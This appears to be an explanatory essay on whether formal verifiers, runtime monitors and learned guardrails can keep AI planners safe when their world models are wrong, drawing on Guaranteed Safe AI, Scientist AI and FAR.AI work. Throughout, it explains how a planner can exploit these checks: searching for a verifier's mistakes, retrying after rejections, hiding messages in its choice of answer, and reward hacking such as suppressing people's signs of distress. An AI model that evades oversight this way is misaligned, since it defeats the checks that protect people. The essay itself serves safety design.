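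There is less evidence of competent failure from planning agents, and it comes from evaluators. The clearest robot example is the policy that opened the wrong drawer. It completed the action skillfully, and training against a learned reward model made that action more common, but the mistake was simple and anyone watching could see it. No experiment here shows a capable planner pursuing a harmful outcome over a long period because of an error in its world model.

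A better world model could still make competent failures more common. Suppose the heater stands on the far side of the wall, next to the route to the charger. While its model contains the false gap, the robot drives at the wall and never reaches the heater. Once someone repairs the model, the robot goes through the door and parks at the heater.

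## Does a formal verifier help if the world model it relies on is wrong?

A formal verifier can reject every plan that its world model predicts will do harm. But if the model wrongly predicts that a harmful plan is safe, the verifier will certify that plan, and a strong planner may then choose it.

### Three parts and a proof

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious faults. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

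Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Outputs take effect only after they pass this check, so the system that proposes them can be a black box.

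Suppose engineers add a verifier to the robot whose model shows a gap in the wall. The specification is that the robot never hits anything. The verifier follows a proposed route through the model and proves that no step ends in a collision. For the route through the gap, this proof is correct because the model contains no wall there. But the real wall has no gap, so the robot hits it when it follows the verified route.

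Even if the model is wrong, a proof that covers every route rules out any collision the model would predict. A tester who tries 10,000 routes out of a million may overlook such a collision, and a planner could find it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, which runs from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proven limit on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need one of the top three levels. But even a level 10 verifier can't rule out a collision that the model fails to predict.

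The specification can be wrong too. "Never harm anyone" is harder to formalise than "never hit anything". The model must also represent whatever the specification mentions, so a verifier can't check a rule against breaking vases if it relies on a value-equivalent model that treats broken and intact vases alike.

### Where learning enters

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers managed to build it.

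| Level | World model | Role of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The training data contain unstated assumptions about the world |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Learning produces the whole model |
| 2 | Probabilistic models of cause and effect, generated by a learned system | Learning produces the models, and people test the system against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts audit in full | Learning may help to write the models |
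| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Learning may propose models, which must then pass the proof |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | None |

The models that planners exploited in the robot experiments are at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. One of their remedies, at level 2, is to infer a probability distribution over many possible models instead of relying on one. Calculating this distribution exactly is usually impossible, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and that network could make its own errors.

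A single system can combine world models with different levels of rigor. For example, engineers might use physics to prove properties of a car's sensors and use a much rougher model of other drivers.

### One harmful plan in a million

Suppose an agent can choose among a million plans, of which 1,000 are harmful. The verifier certifies all 999,000 safe plans. It also certifies one harmful plan because of a flaw in the world model.

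If the agent picked at random from all million plans, it would do harm once in 1,000 tries, compared with about once in a million if it picked at random from the certified plans. The verifier has misjudged only one plan and made the agent about a thousand times safer.

Suppose a planner picks the certified plan with the highest predicted reward. If the flaw is unrelated to reward, the harmful plan is no more likely to rank first than any other, and the risk is still about one in a million. But one flaw can easily affect the predictions of both safety and reward. The false gap, for example, makes the robot's route look both free of collisions and short. If the flaw gives the harmful plan the highest predicted reward, a planner that compares every certified plan will always pick it.

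The risk grows with the number of plans the planner searches. A planner that compares 1,000 randomly chosen certified plans has a 0.1% chance of encountering the harmful one, and with 100,000 plans the chance is 10%. A planner that moves its search towards plans with high predictions, as CEM does, could find it much sooner.

Designers could give the verifier a different world model from the planner's, so that a flaw in one need not appear in the other. This helps less if harmful plans really are rewarding, and they often are, since cutting corners saves time and money. Suppose all 1,000 harmful plans earn more than any safe one, and the verifier would wrongly certify one of them. If the planner can keep proposing its next-best plan after each rejection, it will reach the wrongly certified plan before a safe one, in effect searching for the verifier's mistakes.

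A low average error rate is therefore not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If the verifier has proved a policy safe in the model, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the world model's chance of error at each step, ε, is one in a million, a 1,000-step plan has at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding every error. But ε has to hold for the policy the agent executes. An engineer who measures it on recorded behaviour may get one in a million even though the planner's chosen plan is certain to run into the flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a strong planner can exploit an inaccurate specification, and the same reasoning applies to an inaccurate world model.

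### What the critics doubt

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI begin by distinguishing a program from the world it runs in. Engineers used formal methods to check the onboard computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof covered the software's logic, but not the landing itself or the possibility of a faulty transistor. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

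The critics also think the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine for making DNA never produces anything dangerous. The critics respond that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

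Another doubt is whether the verifier can check every situation. One robot in a room of 100 squares has 100 possible positions, but ten robots, each in its own such room, have 10²⁰ combinations of positions, too many to check one by one in the time available. The verifier can instead merge similar situations and check the merged ones, but then the proof depends on how well it merges them.

Defenders reply that merging can be done safely. If a model merges the squares on both sides of the wall, it can allow for the possibility that the robot gets through and the possibility that it doesn't. The resulting risk limit may be too loose to certify anything useful, but then the agent stays idle and does no damage. One proponent agreed that the hard part is finding a good enough framework for building the world models.

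Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that an AI system is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that it could do this only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can check.

### Do the replies solve the selection problem?

Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on these methods, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that every model is imperfect. She argues that an imperfect model can still support a guarantee if it is suitably cautious.

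A conservative model allows a set of possible outcomes instead of predicting a single one, and the verifier must prove that a plan is safe for all of them. For example, the model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way. A model of a pedestrian could allow any movement up to running speed.

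If the set of outcomes the model allows for includes what really happens, the verifier can no longer certify the harmful plan, however long the planner searches. For the robot, the model would allow for a wall everywhere that nobody has tested whether the way is clear.

But the verifier also rejects safe plans. For example, Ammann proposes screening a virus by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, comparing each one with every protein on the cell's surface. This avoids simulating a human body, but it would rule out some useful gene therapies.

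Someone also has to make sure the set is wide enough. Collecting several learned models isn't sufficient, because the robot still gets its certificate if they all contain the false gap.

Ammann wants people to write the world models with help from AI systems, which could suggest parts of a model or look for surprising consequences. An auditor could easily notice a missing stretch of wall in a floor plan, but would have little chance of finding the same error in the weights of a neural network.

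Suppose an audit has a 99% chance of catching the flaw in the numerical example. The planner then executes the harmful plan with probability 1% instead of 100%. That risk is still 10,000 times the one-in-a-million estimate based on the verifier's average error.

Ammann thinks the approach suits narrow domains like power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand fairly well. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend heavily on what individual people do.

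A narrow domain helps if it allows fewer plans, because each plan is another chance for a flaw in the world model to go unnoticed. If each plan has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmful and being certified anyway, a domain with a million plans probably contains such a plan, but one with 1,000 plans has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. But a narrow domain can still allow many plans. A grid controller with 20 switches has about a million possible settings at any moment.

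A clever AI system could also hide a message or a harmful side effect in its choice among acceptable answers. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, or limiting how much information the choice can carry.

Limiting the planner's options also reduces the selection problem. If the planner can choose only from 1,000 certified plans drawn at random, the harmful plan is among them 0.1% of the time. But requiring a unique answer could backfire. If the task is to find the safe plan with the highest reward, the harmful plan is the only correct answer according to the flawed model.

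The verifier can also check just the next few steps. In one design that Ammann describes, a powerful controller runs the system, and a simpler backup can bring it to safety. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still do this after the next couple of steps, not that the powerful controller is safe forever.

If the model's error is one in 1,000 per step, the earlier bound guarantees only a 37% probability of safety over 1,000 steps, but 99.8% over two. Repeating the two-step guarantee 500 times brings the figure back to 37%, unless the agent learns from its observations in between. The model also has to be right about which states the backup can recover from.

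### Watching for mistakes while the agent acts

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a backup when the two differ, as does Ammann. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested such a system in *When World Models Lie*.

At each step, the system measures the distance between the features the world model predicted and those inferred from the new camera image. It uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction might be, then searches within that distance of the prediction for the state with the worst safety score. If that score is too low, a backup policy takes over. When the model has been accurate, the system searches a smaller region and intervenes less.

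In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved one and a half times as fast as in the training data. Several copies of the predictor still made similar predictions, so a system that relied on differences between them gave no warning, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's system detected the prediction errors as soon as the car entered the zone and steered it away from an obstacle.

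They also ran a test with a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recordings of failed attempts and counted how often each system prevented the failure. When the camera images arrived late, the best alternative prevented half as many failures as theirs. Their system took about 40 milliseconds per step, fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

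Such a monitor needs a visible error before the harm occurs. The slippery floor produced one, but the robot that drives towards the false gap may detect no error until it hits the wall. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten harmful plans in time would still let one in ten cause harm. Cao and Bansal point out that their method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the allowed distance, but the limit holds only if the new run resembles the calibration runs, and the backup's interventions can break that condition.

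### How large a learned model can anyone verify?

The closest thing to a verified learned world model in these experiments controls simulated robot arms in three small tasks. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, trained a model on camera images and used it to plan with a safety margin:

1. They measured the model's prediction errors on recordings it had not trained on.
2. From these they calculated an error bound for each step. To keep the total risk below 5% over ten steps, for example, each bound must hold with a probability of 99.5%.
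3. They trained a second network to recognise forbidden states, and set its threshold cautiously using labelled images.
4. For each plan, the planner calculates a "tube" that contains all the states the robot could reach if the errors stay within their bounds. It looks for a plan whose whole tube avoids the forbidden states and stays close to the calibration data.

They compared this planner with one that had the same safety rule but no margin for error, and with one that had no safety rule.

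| Task and safety rule | Safe trials with the margin | Safe trials with the rule but no margin | Safe trials without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: limit the angle of one joint | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope: avoid an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

The margin made a large difference on Cube and Rope, where a planner that relied on the model's exact predictions often broke the rule. It had little effect on performance. The safe planner reached the goal in all the Reacher trials, 97% of the Cube trials and 89% of the Rope trials. It took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step on one graphics card. On real robot arms, Nath and colleagues tested only the planner without safety rules.

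The formal guarantee assumes that errors during planning follow the same pattern as errors in the calibration data. The selection problem can break this assumption. Even if the bound covers 99.5% of recorded errors, a planner that favours plans with unusually good predicted outcomes might take many steps where the error exceeds the bound. In the maze experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model that ranked recorded plans usefully did no better than chance at ranking plans optimised against it.

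Nath and colleagues tried to make the assumption realistic by calibrating on varied starts and goals and by keeping plans close to that data. Their results are encouraging, but they ran only 35 trials of the safe planner per task. Even if all 35 were safe, that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, far above one in a million.

For anything much more complicated, verified learned models are still an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes sound simplifications of physical laws as hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of agents, in which people can formally analyse the agents' learned models. It cites early work in which researchers could measure how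 much accuracy a learned model loses by simplifying its environment.

### Safeguarded AI turns to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched to put these ideas into practice and Ammann directs. The original 2024 plan was to have AI systems do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

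ARIA changed the plan in November 2025, when it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money instead into an open-source toolkit for writing formal models and specifications and checking proofs about them.

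ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also lists eight new cybersecurity projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents.

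Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient and still hopes to reach power grids, transport and medical devices later.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure to build good world models. But the new focus on software avoids much of the difficulty of building them. The rules of a programming language define what each instruction does, so a verifier needs no learned model to predict how a program will behave. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that this can work when its formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew.

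As AI systems get better at finding proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have already broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the physical behaviour of the hardware. The proofs about the software were still valid, but they relied on the false assumption that the hardware would work as designed.

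## Can a learned guardrail withstand a planner stronger than itself?

A formal verifier needs a world model that people can audit. If nobody can write one, designers can instead train a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks those it rates too risky. Because the estimate comes from a learned model, a planner may find harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe. The likelihood of this depends more on how freely the planner can search for such actions and what it gains by finding them than on which of the two systems is more capable.

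### Blocking an action if any plausible theory predicts harm

Suppose the robot hasn't yet touched the stretch of wall in front of the charger. There may or may not be a gap there, but an ordinary learned model tends to predict just one of the two. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead keep many theories of the world and weight them by Bayes' rule. Each theory's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to the data so far. Their guardrail blocks an action if any theory with enough weight predicts too much harm.

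They compare the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if the person who is right is in the minority. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm may be too cautious, but it never underestimates the danger. Some theories fit the data much better than others, so the guardrail first drops those that the data have nearly ruled out:

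1. It ranks the theories by weight.
2. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. For a proposed action, it takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
4. It blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the theory that the wall has a gap has a weight of 95%, and the theory that the wall is solid has 5%. The average risk of a collision is 5%, so a guardrail that blocked routes only when the average risk exceeded 10% would let the robot drive. A guardrail that uses the list with α at 0.01 blocks the route, because the solid-wall theory stays on the list and predicts that a collision is certain.

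The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and starts with some weight p. With probability at least 1 − α/p, the following then holds for every action at every step:

true risk ≤ highest risk predicted by any remaining theory

If the wall is solid and that theory started with a weight of 20%, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%. The proof works because misleading data rarely push the true theory's weight down far. For example, the chance that the weight ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most one in 20.

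The bound covers every action at once, so it avoids the selection problem that weakens a verifier with a low average error rate. As long as the true theory stays on the list, the guardrail doesn't underestimate the risk of any action. A planner that compares a million actions is then no more likely to find an underestimate than one that compares ten.

Keeping several theories also helps when the data can't settle what counts as harm. Suppose a sensor has correctly recorded all of the robot's collisions so far. "Harm is a collision" and "harm is a collision that the sensor records" then fit the data equally well. If the guardrail keeps both theories, it blocks a plan that disables the sensor and then hits something, because the first still predicts harm.

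### What caution costs

The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list, because the weight may then move to the theories that fit the data best, and all of these could contain the false gap. A complete theory of the world would also be far too large to work with, and nobody can calculate the weights exactly for a realistic list. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate the calculation with neural networks, but they say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the network's risk estimates. A learned approximation may therefore lack the exact calculation's protection against search.

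A long list of theories also makes the guardrail very cautious. If a million theories start with equal weight, a 95% guarantee requires α to be no more than one in 20 million. The guardrail then has to account for extremely unlikely theories, and at least one theory will probably predict harm from almost any useful action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a small game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 turns and learns their rewards by playing. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the game "explodes" and ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The guardrail starts with 1,024 equally weighted descriptions of how the rewards work. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

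With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent often blew up. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. The threshold mattered too, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

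With a large α, the guardrail overestimated risk more often than the theory required, but mostly for less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated that chance. Average accuracy can therefore hide errors on dangerous actions. The agent in this game chose actions by their expected reward and did not look for flaws in the guardrail, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would fare against a planner that did.

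### Scientist AI as a guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a much larger system based on the same principle. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories of cause and effect, and a neural network called the inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, the system would consider several plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high.

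They designed it partly to prevent model exploitation. A model that uses only one explanation is sometimes overconfident, which lets an optimiser find what they call "false treasures", rewards that exist in the model but not in reality. The gap in the wall is an example. A system that also includes the theory that the wall is solid would treat the route as uncertain.

Scientist AI's proposers expect more computation to make it safer. Its theories about the world can generate unlimited imagined examples for training its inference machine, so a shortage of real data doesn't limit how well the machine learns to apply them. The training objective has a single best solution, the probability that Bayes' rule gives for each question, and a larger network with more training should come closer to it. By contrast, more computation can help a system that maximises reward find flaws in the reward.

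This argument shows that the guardrail approaches the best conclusion from its data, but the data may not reveal the danger. If nothing the system has learned suggests a solid wall, even perfect reasoning won't produce a warning. With limited computation, the system may also miss good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories and using a stricter threshold where its probabilities are uncertain. A stricter threshold helps when the estimate is slightly off, but it can't be relied on if no theory on the list predicts harm.

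The planner can use extra computation too, and the convergence argument doesn't show that the guardrail's dangerous mistakes become rarer fast enough to keep up.

### An honest predictor can still be wrong

A guardrail with its own goals could also be dangerous, since it might approve harmful actions on purpose. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a suitable training process is very unlikely to produce a predictor with its own goals. They would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after it answers. The dataset would also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without imitating their goals.

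They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail switched on, would raise the risk of a chosen harm above an acceptable level. Their main result is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by their performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes, and C to be modest because training never rewards harm.

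For example, suppose a chatbot could cause severe mental harm to 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this figure only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. One false belief could cause all 10,000 mistakes, much as one labelling error misled every version of the model on the Wall task. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice.

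We can conclude little about a strong planner from this result. An honest predictor's mistakes may be uncoordinated, but a planner can combine them by choosing actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. This is an inference from the theorem's limits. Bengio and colleagues exclude from its scope adversarial questions, the safety of agents built on the predictor, and honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

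So far, Scientist AI exists mainly as a research plan and theory. Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build it. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described it as under construction. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components.

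LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes experiments to test the assumptions of the safety case. The research listed on LawZero's website includes a study of whether language models detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, but no test of a Scientist AI guardrail against an agent.

### Putting the guardrail inside the planner

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, would make safety part of what the planner searches for. LeCun's design, known as objective-driven AI, is an agent that looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers hard-wire one part of the cost, which works somewhat like innate drives such as pain. A learned critic estimates how much of this cost will arise later. Guardrail costs, such as a large penalty for hitting a person, sit alongside the cost of the task:

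total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

The agent looks for safe plans from the start, so it doesn't waste time on dangerous ones that a separate guardrail would reject. LeCun expects such agents to be controllable. He sees AI safety as an engineering problem like aviation safety, which people solve by testing and adding safeguards.

Hard-wiring a cost stops training from changing it, but the planner still applies it to predicted outcomes. If the world model contains the false gap, it predicts no collision, so the predicted collision cost is zero and the robot drives into the wall. As in the maze experiments by Liu and colleagues, a search can lower the predicted cost without lowering the real one. A larger benefit can also outweigh an ordinary cost. If breaking a vase adds 10 points of cost and the shortcut past it removes 12, the agent breaks the vase. A strict limit would prevent that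 trade but wouldn't correct the prediction error.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raises a different objection. Byrnes argues that the design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves the hard problem of what to write into the hard-wired cost. In Byrnes's view, the central danger is that a plan could harm people even when every part works as intended, with the world model correctly predicting the plan's results and the critic scoring them. For example, if designers penalise signs of distress in the people around the agent, the agent could lower its cost by preventing people from showing distress, without making them any happier.

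LeCun replies to such worries that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a drive to dominate. That may be true, but the agent in this example could do harm without one if its cost function leaves out something people care about. More accurate predictions would help it carry out the plan, so this is a competent failure, unlike the robot's collision with the wall.

Learning can add further faults. The critic may estimate future costs badly, or the part that proposes actions may learn to pursue something other than a low cost. Byrnes does see an advantage in separate parts, because researchers know which one predicts the world and which one assigns value, and can work on each. Sceptics answer that these labels can mislead, because a critic has to learn a good deal about the world and about planning in order to estimate future costs.

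### Ability and incentive

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers a way to compare these designs. It calls the AI that acts in the world the main system, and any model that helps train or check it a helper. The helper is likely to fail if the main system can exploit it and has an incentive to. The main system has that incentive when it aims for a high score from the helper.

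A planner's ability to get past a guardrail depends on its information about the guardrail as well as its computing power. The planner may know only roughly how the guardrail works, it may be able to query it on any input, or it may have a complete copy.

FAR.AI judged the risk of exploitation to be high when a system trains on a learned reward model, because the system has a strong incentive to exploit the model even if its ability to do so is only moderate. It rated the risk low to medium for imitation of human demonstrations, since the system gains nothing by fooling anyone, though it also ends up at roughly human level. It gave the same rating to a helper that only audits the finished system, because the system gets no training signal for fooling the helper and can't easily practise against it.

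The Go program KataGo lost to an opponent that human amateurs can beat and that took less than 14% as much computation to train. A learned guardrail can therefore fail against a planner that is weaker than it in most respects, and a stronger planner would defeat it more easily.

In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It subjectively estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It set a fairly low bar by counting the problem as solved if nobody could exploit the systems in practice to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI also called for measurements of how robustness grows with model size, which would help to show whether a guardrail can keep pace with a planner.

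### Giving the planner less to gain

The table applies these two quantities to the designs discussed so far. The entries follow from how each design works, and no experiment has compared the designs.

| Design | What the planner can find out about the guardrail | What it gains from an underestimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the guardrail's score | A score for every attempt | A higher reward |
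| Guardrail cost inside the objective | A predicted cost for every candidate plan | A lower total cost |
| Separate guardrail, unlimited proposals | Whether each proposal passed | Permission for a plan it prefers |
| Separate guardrail, one proposal, then a safe backup | Nothing before it commits itself | The same permission, but with one chance |

Bayesian caution mainly reduces the planner's ability to exploit the guardrail, because the guardrail rates fewer harmful actions as safe. It does not change the planner's incentive to find those that remain. LeCun's design gives the planner the same incentive to find plans whose danger the guardrail underestimates as to find plans that are actually safe. A separate guardrail removes the direct incentive if the planner never sees its score, because the planner then searches only for plans that do the task well.

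An indirect incentive remains if the planner can try again after each rejection, as it does with a formal verifier. Limiting the number of proposals and then switching to a safe backup therefore greatly reduces the risk of accepting a harmful plan, even if the guardrail doesn't improve. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 1,000 at random and the planner's favourite plans are all harmful, cutting the limit from 100 proposals to one lowers the risk from about 10% to 0.1%.

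Designers can also reintroduce the incentive during training. If the guardrail blocks actions while the agent is learning, the agent loses some reward each time, so training favours any action that passes, including unsafe actions that the guardrail mistakes for safe ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using Scientist AI to evaluate agents in training as well as to filter their actions later. By FAR.AI's reasoning, the later filter would be less trustworthy if the agent had been trained on the same system's evaluations. Even a final inspection becomes less reliable if a company keeps adjusting an expensive model until it passes.

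If a planner's objective doesn't reflect the guardrail's standards, the guardrail may reject most of its proposals, so designers will want to give the planner some guidance. They could use one risk model inside the planner's objective and keep a second, trained separately on different data, for the final check. The second model helps only to the extent that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. FAR.AI's Go results suggest that different models do share some mistakes. The opponent trained against KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other strong Go programs. However, a human player on the team adapted the same strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, frequently beat one of those programs.
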